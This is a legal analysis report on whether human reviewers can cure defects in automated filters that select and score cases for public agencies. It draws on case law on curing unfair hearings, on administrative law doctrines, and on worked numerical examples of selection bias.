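# Whether Human Review Can Cure Defects in Automated Decision Pipelines

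## How an automated filter and a human decision fit together

A decision pipeline is a sequence of steps, some automatic and some human, that ends in a decision about a person or an organisation. Tax offices, welfare agencies, immigration services and banks run such pipelines. Usually, software first scores, ranks, flags or routes the cases, and an official then decides them. In this report, the software step is called the filter and the official is called the reviewer.

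Palmiotto observes in *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) that governments tend to answer objections to a filter by saying that the tool does not make the final decision. Whether that answer is good enough is a question about the rule of law, the principle that those who hold public power must act within the law. A proper human decision at the end might make up for a filter that was biased, secret, inaccurate or unauthorised, but it is less clear how it could do so if the filter also determined which cases any official would open.

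The Department for Work and Pensions has used an opaque algorithm to choose which claims to investigate for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, according to *AI and Public Law*, a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice (Sales, 2025). Suppose the algorithm picks a claimant, and an investigator asks for bank statements, finds savings above the limit and correctly stops the payment. The claimant can still ask why the department investigated this claim and not a neighbour's, and the investigator probably does not know.

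### What a filter does before anyone decides

Galetta and Hofmann (2023) write in *Evolving AI-based automation* that most automation in public administration is used in the opening and investigation phases of a procedure, well before the final decision. A filter can do three things in these phases, and many systems combine two or more.

An automated filter can choose which cases a human examines. Italy's energy regulator, ARERA, relies on AI tools to pick the companies it scrutinises. The EU's rules for ETIAS, a pre-travel check on visitors who need no visa, work in a similar way. Software issues the authorisation if the databases and risk rules return no hits, and an official looks at the application only if they return one. Every refusal therefore involves a human, but no one reviews the applications that the software cleared. In pipelines of this kind, the agency usually never learns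 whether the filter sorted those cases correctly.

A filter can also attach a score, a flag or a recommendation to a file. The official then sees the case and is formally free to disagree. Galetta and Hofmann doubt that this freedom is always real, even without automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for). An official who wanted to start afresh would have to search all the underlying databases by hand and justify the extra effort, and would rarely have the time. The discretion of the person "pushing the final button" may therefore be illusory. A flag can also affect someone before anyone acts on it. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts the court's finding on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, that submitting a risk report about someone had no legal effect but did affect that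 person significantly.

Finally, the filter may set how much time and scrutiny a case gets. After Brexit, Britain had to process applications from European residents who wanted to stay, more than 7.2 million of them by the end of March 2023. Software sorted the applications and assigned the more complex ones to more senior caseworkers. The European Commission has treated this kind of case management as low risk, reasoning that officials who received an unsuitable case would pass it on by hand. Palmiotto is more concerned and compares it with hospital triage, where a patient wrongly given a green code instead of a red one may come to serious harm. The Commission's reasoning seems to hold only if the official who receives a misrouted case has the time and knowledge to notice the mistake. Extra scrutiny can also be a heavy burden in itself. A British tool for detecting sham marriages rates couples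 green or red, and the Home Office has interviewed couples rated high risk and visited their homes, or delayed their weddings by up to seventy days.

In all three roles, the filter moves discretion to an earlier point. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems, describes a shift from the moment of decision to "upstream moments of attention-setting". For one high-risk system, the study found that the register contains almost no information on how officers review or interpret the signals they receive.

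Data protection law has trouble with this arrangement because it is concerned mainly with the end of the pipeline. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision falls outside it if a human was meaningfully involved. Most of the migration and asylum systems that Palmiotto examined had a human somewhere in the process. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, describe five complications in multi-stage pipelines. Two of these are that an early automated step can close off outcomes despite later human input, and that human input may be adequate in general but missing for a particular subset of people. Hildebrandt's *Jotwell* review of the article (2022) calls another complication perhaps the most significant, namely that the GDPR's focus on the final decision does not account for how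 earlier automated steps shape the options the last person can choose from.

### The standards

We need a standard to judge whether a filter is at fault. The most widely used list of rule-of-law standards in Europe comes from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which revised it in December 2025. *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) is a guide for overall assessment, and the Commission does not present every item as mandatory in all circumstances, but the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice have both used the earlier version as a point of reference. Six of the checklist's standards matter for decision pipelines.

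Legal authority means that a public body may act only under powers that the law gives it. The Commission applies this principle to AI, saying that law must regulate any use of AI systems by public authorities. Sales adds that a statute allowing an official to delegate a decision to another human does not necessarily allow "delegation" to a machine.

Equal treatment requires an authority to treat similar situations alike unless it has an objective and reasonable justification, which must include a legitimate aim and proportionate means. This duty applies both to officials applying the law and to legislators writing it. The Commission considers selective enforcement of sanctions an obstacle to proper implementation and notes that discrimination can arise when a human decision-maker confirms a system's bias.

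An official must weigh the factors the statute makes relevant, disregard those it excludes, and in principle give the person concerned the reasons for the decision. Where an AI system made a recommendation, the Commission also expects that recommendation to be explained in terms citizens can understand.

A fair hearing lets the people affected give their side before the authority makes its decision. Sales sees two separate benefits: the person may supply facts that the official lacked, and the experience of being listened to by another human has some value.

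Publicity means that people should be able to find the law, foresee roughly how officials will apply it to them, and know when a public authority is using an AI system.

Access to a court means that an independent and impartial body can review what the authority did. This depends partly on claimants knowing which part of a decision came from the system and which from a human. Without that information, they will find it hard to say what went wrong, so the Commission wants authorities to make the division clear.

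In *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2024) uses six principles of EU law: legality, legal certainty, the prohibition of arbitrariness, equality before the law, judicial review and the separation of powers. Most of these closely match standards in the list above. The separation of powers does not, but it underlies the standard of legal authority, because whoever turns a statute into code also interprets it. Smuha's example is a Belgian rule under which migrants may apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify the application. The legislature left the phrase open so that officials could respond to unforeseen situations. A programmer would have to decide beforehand what counts as exceptional, and it is unclear who authorized the programmer to make that decision or who checks it.

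Smuha concludes that automation can damage all six principles, but not that it always does. She says she chose examples that pose a risk.

### The case for automation

Automation can also serve the rule of law, and this argument deserves real weight where an agency decides millions of cases. An immigration or welfare officer cannot compare today's reasoning with every past decision to make sure that like cases came out alike, but Sales points out that an automated system can. Officials also act on whim, sometimes without knowing it, whereas a program applies the same test each time, at least if its designers have kept bias out of the rules and the data. Designers can also make the system record each step, so that a citizen or a court can later reconstruct how the authority used its power.

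Smuha calls a related benefit "law-by-design". Developers write a legal condition into the system itself so that officials cannot skip it, or they require officials to enter a justification if they want to depart from the system's suggestion. In theory, this discourages illegal and corrupt departures. Galetta and Hofmann go further and suggest that public bodies might in some instances have a legal duty to use automation.

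Indiana's attempt to automate welfare decisions shows the drawback of limiting officials' discretion. In 2006, after two employees of the state's welfare agency had committed fraud, the state launched a plan to outsource and automate eligibility checks for several programmes, including food stamps and Medicaid health insurance. Smuha, drawing on the work of the writer Virginia Eubanks, reports that the new rules treated almost any departure from procedure, even a missed phone call from a caseworker, as a refusal to cooperate and therefore as grounds for denying benefits. The system was consistent, but the extra step that restrained corrupt officials also made it harder for honest caseworkers to correct mistakes.

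The argument from audit trails looks stronger than the one from consistency, because applying an unsound rule consistently has no value, whereas a good record is most useful when the rule is unsound. A fraud officer who picks files on a hunch leaves no record to examine, but a filter can log every case it passed over. Somebody outside the agency has to be able to see that log, however. In English judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions, courts do not ordinarily order the disclosure of documents, and Sales expects that claimants against automated systems may need to obtain the code itself.

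### Five kinds of defect

A defect is a fault in the filter that breaches a legal standard. It helps to separate five kinds, because what a reviewer can do about a defect depends heavily on its kind.

The simplest defect is a wrong output in a single case, such as when the software confuses two people with the same name or reads an old address as a current one. A reviewer who has the full file and enough time can see the mistake and correct it. Defenders of human review usually have this situation in mind.

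A filter with an unlawful criterion works as its designers built it, but the design is wrong. It may use a characteristic that the law forbids or that has no bearing on the decision, or it may weigh a proper one in the wrong direction. Idaho used a statistical formula to set benefit budgets for disabled adults, and a class action revealed some of its contents. An entry for "other neurological impairment(s)" reduced one type of budget by $8,095. A need for help with feeding took off $5,715, and a need for total support with laundry took off $4,201. A human assessor would have known that greater needs call for more money, but someone who saw only one client's final total might well have missed the error. Correcting that total would have left the formula in place for everyone else.

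Galetta and Hofmann distinguish the legality of a system from the legality of the individual decisions that officials make with its help. Unlawful decisions may indicate that the system is unlawful, but an unlawful system does not necessarily make every decision unlawful. Much of the legal argument about human review is about when a decision made with an unlawful system can still be lawful.

Even an accurate filter can lack legal authority. Perhaps no law allows the agency to use software for the purpose, or a statute gives the decision to a particular officer who has in practice handed it over. Sales thinks this may not be a significant problem where a human actively makes the decision and uses AI as an aid. He finds the question harder where a person only supervises the system and takes no part in individual cases.

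Reasons may also be missing or secret. Sales distinguishes three sources of opacity: owners who conceal how a system works to protect intellectual property, readers who do not understand code, and systems so complex that any human would struggle to understand them. Reviewers can give their own reasons for the final decision, but they usually cannot explain why they received the file.

The remaining defect is in selection, where the fault lies in which cases reach the reviewer, not in the finding about any of them. It is easy to overlook, partly because lawyers tend to regard selection as the safe use of the technology. Sales himself suggests that officials with discretionary powers may have to use AI only as an aid, such as a triage system that raises "red flags" for a human to consider in detail. This protects the people flagged from a mechanical decision, but it does not address how the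 system chooses whom to flag.

### A pipeline in which every sanction is correct

In this invented example, the selection defect is the only fault. Groups A and B each contain 50,000 benefit claimants, and 1,000 of the claims in each group are wrongful. The filter sends a random 10% of Group A and a random 2% of Group B to review. The reviewers sanction every wrongful claim they see and clear every honest one. The figures below are expected averages.

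| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrongful claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims sent to review | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful claims found and sanctioned | 100 | 20 |
| Hit rate (wrongful claims per claim reviewed) | 2% | 2% |
| Honest claimants investigated | 4,900 | 980 |
| Wrongful claims nobody reviewed | 900 | 980 |
| Share of the whole group sanctioned | 0.2% | 0.04% |

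All 120 sanctions are correct, and Group A receives five times as many as Group B although its members break the rules no more often. Reviewers found two wrongful claims in every hundred files from either group, so membership of Group A did not predict fraud. A manager who looks only at the counts will see 100 offenders against 20 and may wrongly conclude that the filter has found where the fraud is. The uneven selection caught no extra fraud. Had the agency sent 6% of each group to review, it would still have examined 6,000 files and found 120 wrongful claims, 60 in each group.

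Better reviewers would not help, since these are already perfect. It is also unclear who would complain. The 100 sanctioned members of Group A did make wrongful claims and would lose an appeal on the facts. The 4,900 honest claimants were investigated and cleared, so they have no sanction to appeal against. The 980 people in Group B whose wrongful claims nobody opened have good reason not to complain.

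An authority has a duty to apply the law equally, so it needs a justification for investigating one group five times as heavily as another. In this example it has none. A person who broke the rules may have no right to escape a sanction merely because others did, but that doesn't justify the unequal investigations, most of which fell on honest claimants. If wrongful claims really were five times as common in Group A, the hit rates would differ and the agency would at least have an argument, though whether a court should accept it is a separate question.

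How large the disparity looks depends on the measure. The sanction rates differ by only 0.16 percentage points, but one is five times the other. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) study the same contrast between absolute and relative gaps for scarce benefits such as housing support, and their mathematics also applies to scarce investigators. They assume no discrimination within a priority category, so that everyone in it has the same chance, and show that under a strict ranking the ratio between two groups' chances can still grow without limit as resources shrink.

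Suppose the agency ranks the same 100,000 claimants and puts 2,000 of them in a top category, 1,900 from Group A and 100 from Group B. If it can afford 2,000 reviews, it examines only that category, which means 3.8% of Group A and 0.2% of Group B, a ratio of 19. If it can afford 50,000, it examines the top category and draws the other 48,000 at random from everyone else, so the rates are about 51% and 49%. A budget cut alone would therefore turn a trivial disparity into a very large one, even though the ranking stays the same.

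Real filters are harder to check than the one in the table because they usually take the cases with the highest scores instead of picking at random within each group. The hit rate then describes only the people they picked and may not reflect the group as a whole. Comparing hit rates across groups therefore cannot prove whether the selection was fair. To find out, an agency has to record how many people from each group it sent to review and have reviewers open a random sample of the files that the filter passed over. Without that sample, it cannot reliably estimate the table's count of wrongful claims that nobody reviewed.

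## When a later decision can repair an earlier fault

Courts were dealing with decisions with flawed first stages long before agencies had computers. In the usual case, one panel treats somebody unfairly, a second panel rehears the matter fairly, and the loser asks a court to set the outcome aside because of the first panel's conduct. If the court refuses, lawyers say that the second hearing cured the defect, meaning that the fault occurred but is no longer a ground for overturning the decision. A government that defends an automated filter by pointing to the official at the end of the pipeline is in effect arguing that the official's review cures the filter's defects.

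### Fair hearings after unfair ones

The best-known authority concerns a racehorse called Count Mayo, which ran at Randwick in Sydney in March 1976. The New Zealand Press Association's *Injunction continued* reports that stewards of the Australian Jockey Club accused the owner, Fred Calvin, and the jockey of not letting the horse run on its merits, and disqualified both for twelve months. They gave the stable foreman the same penalty. The same agency's *Count Mayo's owner to seek injunction* reports that the club's committee then dismissed the owner's and jockey's appeals but allowed the foreman's. Calvin argued in court that the stewards' decision was void because they had denied him a fair hearing, which would have meant that there was no decision to appeal to the committee.

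The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from New South Wales, rejected this argument in *Calvin v Carr* (1979). Lord Wilberforce accepted that an unfair decision is invalid, but thought it may have some legal effect until a court or another competent body declares it invalid. He said that treating it as non-existent would be "wholly unreal". An unlawful risk flag is similar in practice, since it opens files and holds up payments until someone removes it.

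Lord Wilberforce refused to lay down a general rule about cure and divided the cases into three groups. In the first, an organisation's rules provide for the original body, or a larger version of it, to rehear the case, and the new hearing replaces the old one. Trade union cases are at the other extreme. In *Leary v National Union of Vehicle Builders* (1971), an English judge had asked why a union member should put up with "an unjust trial and a fair appeal". Lord Wilberforce thought that objection might be right for unions, because fellow members' dislike of a rebel could spoil the appeal as well. In the many disputes between these extremes, including Calvin's unsuccessful one, the court asks whether the complainant got a fair result by fair methods in the end.

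However, some appeals do not repair the original fault. The fault may be too flagrant for any rehearing to correct. The appeal body may share the fault, start with its mind made up, or have only a transcript of the first hearing to work from. The last case is the closest parallel to an automated pipeline in which a reviewer sees only the filter's output and the data behind it. In *Whitbread v Mills* (1988), the Employment Appeal Tribunal similarly held that an appeal could not remedy defects in a disciplinary hearing if the appeal panel merely reviewed that hearing instead of holding a new one.

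In *Calvin v Carr*, Lord Wilberforce relied partly on the idea that people who join an organisation agree to accept a decision that is fair in the end, despite some initial defect. That reasoning does not transfer to government bodies such as a tax office, which people do not join. England's Court of Appeal therefore needed a different basis in *R (DR) v Kingsmead School* (2002), when it heard the appeals of two expelled pupils. One of them, AM, was 15 and had fired two plastic pellets at a girl from his school. The governors confirmed his expulsion after a hearing with three faults: the head teacher stayed in the room afterwards and spoke to at least one member of the committee, AM's father received many of the documents only the day before, and the governors refused to admit statements from three other pupils. An independent appeal panel then spent about eight hours on the case over two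 afternoons and reached the same result.

AM's lawyer argued that Parliament had given pupils two fair chances and that AM had received only one. Lord Justice Simon Brown disagreed. Reading the statute as a whole, he concluded that Parliament meant pupils to take their complaints to the appeal panel, which would give them a fresh and fair decision on the merits. He relied on the fact that the panel was independent of the school, had members trained in school discipline, heard all the evidence itself, and could order the school to take the pupil back. He admitted that in one sense the pupil got no redress for the earlier unfairness, because the panel did not supervise the governors. He also said that an appeal could not stand if the earlier unfairness had tainted it, but he found no taint in AM's case.

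Section 45 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority correct certain procedural faults after a decision, including a failure to give reasons or to hear the person concerned. The authority can do this until the end of the last court proceedings in which judges examine the facts. Under section 46, nobody can have a decision annulled solely because the authority broke rules on procedure, form or local jurisdiction, if the breach obviously did not influence the outcome. The Federal Administrative Court held in 2010 that a late hearing cures the fault under section 45 only if the authority really considers the person's arguments, and that an exchange of pleadings in court does not count as such a hearing.

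Both sections deal with procedure. If a filter gives extra points for a characteristic that the law forbids it to consider, the fault is substantive, and neither section allows the authority to correct it by adding a hearing or better reasons.

The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the later body had "full jurisdiction". Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal when a public body determines someone's civil rights. In *Albert and Le Compte v Belgium* (1983), a case about doctors disciplined by a professional body, the Court held that the first body need not meet this standard if a court with full jurisdiction can later review its decision. Full jurisdiction does not always require a complete rehearing. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), the Court accepted a planning inspector's decision although he was not fully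 independent, because he had followed a careful procedure and the High Court could review his decision on points of law.

Eleven years later, the same kind of High Court review was not enough. In *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), a woman had applied late for housing benefit and council tax benefit, and a board that included local councillors had to decide whether she had a good excuse. The board did not believe her. The council would have had to pay the benefit, so its councillors were close to judging their own case, and the High Court had no power to hear her evidence again and decide for itself whether she was honest. The dispute was about a simple fact, and nobody independent ever decided it. A benefit claimant who says that a fraud score rests on a false record is closer to *Tsfayo* than to *Bryan*, so a court would have to be able to examine that record.

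### Why a new trial did not save the mayor's court

In *Ward v Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let a later hearing make up for a fault in an earlier one. The mayor of Monroeville, a village in Ohio, also sat as a judge in traffic cases. He convicted Ward of two offences and fined him $50 for each. From 1964 to 1968, the fines, fees and costs he imposed supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue each year. When new legislation threatened this income, the village hired a management consultant to study the problem.

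Ward could have had a completely new trial in a county court, and the village argued that this would correct any unfairness. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, rejected that argument. He saw nothing to suggest that the chance of a reversal on appeal made the mayor less eager to convict. In any event, a state could not make an unfair trial acceptable by eventually offering a fair one, because Ward had a right to a neutral judge "in the first instance". The ruling covered only contested cases, and the Court left open whether a mayor could still accept a voluntary guilty plea.

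Justice White, joined by Justice Rehnquist, dissented. He objected that the majority had to assume that every mayor would disregard his oath, or that enough would to justify a blanket rule, and he preferred to judge case by case. That objection is weaker against software, because a filter normally applies the same criterion to every file until somebody changes it, while mayors differ in how they respond to temptation.

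The American and English rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Ward faced a criminal penalty and English judges are also stricter about criminal trials. In *Ex parte Rowlands* (1997), Lord Bingham said that Parliament had provided for a trial before magistrates and a retrial in the Crown Court, and must have intended both to be fair. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), where one of the trial judges had earlier investigated the defendant and the government argued unsuccessfully that the later appeal had cured the defect.

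The kind of fault also matters. The governors' lapses in AM's case affected one hearing, and a good second hearing could repair the harm to him. The mayor's financial interest was present in every contested case, including those of motorists who paid the fine and never appealed. A new trial for Ward would not have helped them. Most defects in a filter, including the one in Idaho's budget formula, are more like the mayor's interest than the governors' lapses.

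### An honest decision-maker misled by someone else

In the cases so far, the second decision-maker knew that there had been a first stage and that someone was complaining about it. In many pipelines, the reviewer knows neither. Employment law has had to address this because large employers often let a personnel manager decide based on what other managers report.

Vincent Staub worked as a technician at Proctor Hospital in Illinois and served in the US Army Reserve. Two supervisors were hostile to his military obligations. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that Staub had broken its terms. The hospital's vice president of human resources, who did not share their hostility, looked at his personnel file and dismissed him. Staub complained that the first supervisor had invented the allegation behind the warning, but the vice president did not ask that supervisor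 about it.

In *Staub v Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable for discrimination if the claimant shows that a supervisor acted out of hostility to military service, intended to bring about a dismissal or similar measure, and was a proximate cause of it. The hospital argued that its vice president had made the decision independently. Justice Scalia answered that an independent investigation does not automatically break the chain of causation. The employer escapes liability if the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased report. But the report may still be a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it.

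The UK Supreme Court considered a similar chain of events in *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019). Kamaljeet Jhuti had told her manager that a colleague seemed to be breaking the rules on customer incentives. The manager pressed her to withdraw the allegation, then falsely portrayed her as a poor performer. Royal Mail appointed a second manager to decide whether Jhuti should keep her job. Jhuti was too ill to meet the second manager, who believed the papers she was given and dismissed Jhuti in good faith for poor performance. British law makes a dismissal automatically unfair if whistleblowing was the main reason for it, so the judges had to decide whose reason counted. Lord Wilson held that if someone above an employee in the hierarchy hides the real reason for a dismissal behind an invented one, and the decision-maker accepts the invented reason, a court must treat the hidden reason as the reason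 for the dismissal.

Neither *Staub* nor *Jhuti* applies directly to a filter. Both depend on a person with a bad motive, and software has no motives, although the people who chose its criteria may have had some. In *Jhuti*, Lord Wilson was also dealing with deliberate deception, not an honest mistake passed on to the decision-maker. English discrimination law has been more cautious still. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal refused to combine one employee's discriminatory motive with a colleague's innocent decision, and said that the claimant should complain about the person who supplied the tainted information. The reasoning about causes in *Staub* and *Jhuti* does carry over to a filter. The vice president in *Staub* and the manager in *Jhuti* were both honest, but the earlier fault still explained the result in each case.

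### The conditions for cure

The cases suggest that a later decision can repair an earlier fault only if the reviewer considers the whole matter afresh, can reach a different result, and reopens the point that was defective. The judges did not set these conditions out as a single test, and some of them would have added others, such as independence from the first body. Still, it is hard to see how human review could cure a filter's defect without meeting all three.

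The strength of AM's appeal was that the panel considered the matter afresh and heard all the evidence for itself. Few officials who open a flagged file do anything like this. They usually start from data that the agency's systems have already gathered, with the score on the screen, and Galetta and Hofmann doubt that officials have time to search the databases again by hand. A practical check is whether the official could decide the case without the score. An investigator who obtains bank statements and adds up the savings could do so, but an official who has to judge whether a traveller is "high risk" with little to go on except the rating could not. That official is in the same position as an appeal panel that has only a transcript.

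A reviewer may have the formal power to reach a different result without using it in practice. AM's panel could order the school to take him back, and the Jockey Club's committee showed that it was free to reach a different result when it cleared the foreman. With a filter, it is easy to write the formal power into a manual but harder to get evidence that officials use it. The override rate, meaning the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reject, is hard to interpret on its own, because a low rate may mean either that the filter is good or that the reviewers are passive. It is more informative when compared with the results of an independent audit. If auditors find 100 wrong flags in every 1,000 and reviewers reject 10, then even if all 10 rejections were correct, the reviewers missed 90 wrong flags.

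A reviewer may do well on both counts and still never re-examine the defective point. The vice president in Staub's case had full power to keep him on, but she did not look into whether his supervisor had made up the allegation. Whether someone reviewing an automated filter's output can do better depends on the kind of defect. An investigator who checks a claimant's address will discover that the software used an old one, but one who checks the claimant's savings has no reason to ask whether nationality raised the risk score. If a statute gave the decision to an officer who in practice handed it to a machine, a real decision by that officer removes the fault, but the officer cannot authorize a filter that no law allowed the agency to run.

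A selection defect lies in why one file was opened and not another. In the invented example of Groups A and B, the reviewers considered every case they received afresh. They were free to clear anyone, and cleared 5,880 people. But they had no information about the files the filter passed over. Even if they had known about the imbalance, they could hardly have corrected it by excusing a wrongful claim.

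If a court treated the uneven selection as a procedural fault, the agency could reply that it made no difference to the people sanctioned, which is the idea behind section 46 of the German Act. If the agency had sent 6% of each group to review, it would have sanctioned 60 people in Group A instead of 100. The uneven selection therefore accounts for about 40 of the sanctions, although nobody can tell which 40. A claimant would say that this is a large influence on the outcome. The agency would say that the law required a sanction for every wrongful claim it found, so no other lawful decision was open in any of the 100 cases. German courts often accept this argument where an authority has no discretion. The two sides disagree about whether the outcome is the finding that a claim was wrongful or the fact that this claimant was sanctioned at all.

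### Cases that never arrive and people who never find out

The rules on cure assume that a case reaches a second stage. Calvin, AM and Ward each had an adverse decision and a way to challenge it. A filter also affects people who have no decision to appeal, such as honest claimants whom investigators cleared after weeks of questions, and many people whose cases no official ever reviews. The rules don't help these people because they never had a second hearing.

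People affected by an automated pipeline will often find it hard to challenge its first stage directly. Daly (2023, *Accountable Automated Decision-making*) explains that in judicial review, a regulator's decision to open a file on someone normally creates no enforceable duty. The law requires fairness only when the regulator takes concrete steps towards a sanction. Courts would therefore not review an agency's use of technology to direct scarce enforcement staff except in egregious circumstances. Daly thinks judges might intervene if they had evidence of a pattern, such as an agency targeting a particular group, but such cases are rare because outsiders usually cannot get the evidence.

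German and European law have similar limits. Under section 44a of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, people can generally challenge a procedural step only together with the final decision, which is of little use to someone whose investigation ended without one. In *Fayed v United Kingdom* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 6 did not apply to government inspectors who had investigated a company takeover and published a damning report, because the inspectors did not determine anyone's legal rights.

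The rules also assume the person knows about the first stage. AM's father knew the head teacher had stayed behind with the governors, so he could complain about it. Even so, his lawyer pointed out that a family without legal help would probably never learn that judicial review existed, since the governors' letter was only required to mention the appeal panel. A person screened by a filter may not know there was anything to complain about. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them and their rights.

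In *Barre v Canada* (2022), the Canadian government wanted to strip two women of refugee status and produced photographs to show that they were really Kenyans who had entered on study permits. The women objected that the match had probably come from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women. The decision-maker dismissed the objection. The Federal Court overturned the decision, mainly because the decision-maker had given inadequate reasons for not looking into the government's alleged use of the software. Daly presents the case as judicial review working properly, but it worked because the women suspected that software had been used and said so at the hearing.

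In most cases, the court would not learn about the software at all. Judges in judicial review normally work from the record, meaning the information the decision-maker had at the time. If software sorted the files before they reached an official, the record probably does not include details of the sorting or evidence of how it affected the official. Daly gives the example of officers who receive only the complicated applications because software has approved the simple ones. They may come to treat every application they receive as suspicious, and a court would have no way to notice.

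Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, suggests two ways to narrow this gap. Where an authority invites someone to make representations, fairness already requires it to disclose the gist of the factors that weigh against them, and courts could enforce this duty so that people can respond to what the system relied on. If an authority cannot explain in court how its system works, judges may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to retake it. Both ideas would help people who have received a decision or are about to receive one. But a person whom the filter passed over or investigators cleared would still have no decision for an official to retake.

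### The official who relies on a machine

Another question in English law is whether the official who signed a decision really made it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, uses Oliver Butler's term "augmented" decision-making for arrangements in which AI assists human decision-makers without replacing them. If the human involvement was meaningful, the special safeguards for automated decisions in UK data protection law do not cover an augmented decision, but the ordinary rules of public law still apply because the authority remains legally responsible for what it decides.

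The oldest of these rules forbids unauthorised delegation. If Parliament gives a power to a particular person or body, nobody else may exercise it unless the statute permits it. There is a long-standing practical exception for ministers, whose civil servants may act in their name. The Court of Appeal explained in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that no minister could take thousands of decisions personally, and that the minister answers to Parliament for those decisions. It is doubtful whether this reasoning extends to a computer program, and even more doubtful if the program belongs to an outside supplier.

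Some legislatures have removed the doubt by statute, as Britain did in the Social Security Act 1998, which provides for decisions by computer. Daly finds such provisions of limited use because an authority that is permitted to automate must still meet its other duties. Without them, though, the lack of a human decision-maker can hurt the citizen as well as the agency. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to let him off interest on his tax debt. Most of the judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because the letter did not come from "a mental process of reaching a conclusion".

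The second rule forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means binding themselves in advance when a statute requires them to use judgment. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but had a policy of refusing them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a department that handles many applications may have a policy, even a precise one, as long as its officials are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

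A score with a cut-off is much like the £25 rule, and a department may use one on the same terms, but its willingness to listen has to be real. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) write that unthinking reliance on an algorithmic tool probably breaches the rule against fettering if the algorithm is the department's own, and the rule against improper delegation if it comes from an outside developer. On this view, automation bias is a legal fault as well as a psychological one, and an official can commit it without noticing. They found that fairness problems arising from automation bias had not been a major concern in any of the six countries they studied (France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada).

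### What an official must ask about the system

An official with an open mind may still know too little to decide. *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976) established a duty to inquire. A newly elected council in Greater Manchester had decided to keep its grammar schools, so it had to select pupils quickly while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister lost because he had not found out whether the council could run a tolerable selection without the teachers.

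Huq argues that where an AI system materially influences a decision, the inquiry must cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far it must go would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relied on the output. This seems a modest step from the earlier case, where a minister could not judge the council's plan without knowing whether it would work. An official can likewise hardly judge how much weight to give a risk score without knowing how often such scores are wrong.

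The standard that judges apply makes it hard to challenge a decision for inadequate inquiry. In *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), distant relatives of Richard III argued that the government should have consulted more widely about where to rebury him. The High Court dismissed the claim. The authority mainly decides what inquiries to make, and it need not make further ones merely because they would have been sensible. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, and the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it. An official who has read a supplier's brochure and a short test report might well have done enough to meet this standard.

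Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* (2025) Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough. He argues that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where the system endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq would keep the existing standard. He thinks heavy reliance on a recommendation can make the system's reliability so central to the decision that failing to ask about it is irrational under that standard. His view has some support from *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal said that relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

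The two positions lead to different results when an official has asked something but not enough. If nobody at the agency ever tested the tool, a judge could find that irrational without Craig's stricter review. If the agency has one encouraging figure from the supplier, Huq's approach requires the claimant to prove that no reasonable authority would have stopped there, while Craig's would let the judge examine whether the figure was the right one. Since most agencies will have some figure, Craig's argument seems stronger where a decision affects someone's liberty or basic income.

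*Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (Williams, 2021) uses an example to show why a single score can mislead. An imaginary system has to pick out the suns from 23 shapes, made up of 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. It picks seven shapes, four of which are suns. If the suns stand for wrongful benefit claims and the bolts for honest ones, the same system has quite different scores on different measures.

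| What an official might ask | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many of the flagged claims were wrongful? | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| How many of the wrongful claims did the system flag? | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| How many of the honest claims did it leave alone? | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| How many of the unflagged claims were honest? | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| How many of all the claims did it sort correctly? | 10 of 23 (43%) |

Reviewers see all seven flagged claims, so they can work out the first answer from their own files. The other answers depend on the sixteen claims they never see. An official who diligently investigates every case on her desk could therefore believe that the system is right more often than not, even though it misses ten of the fourteen wrongful claims.

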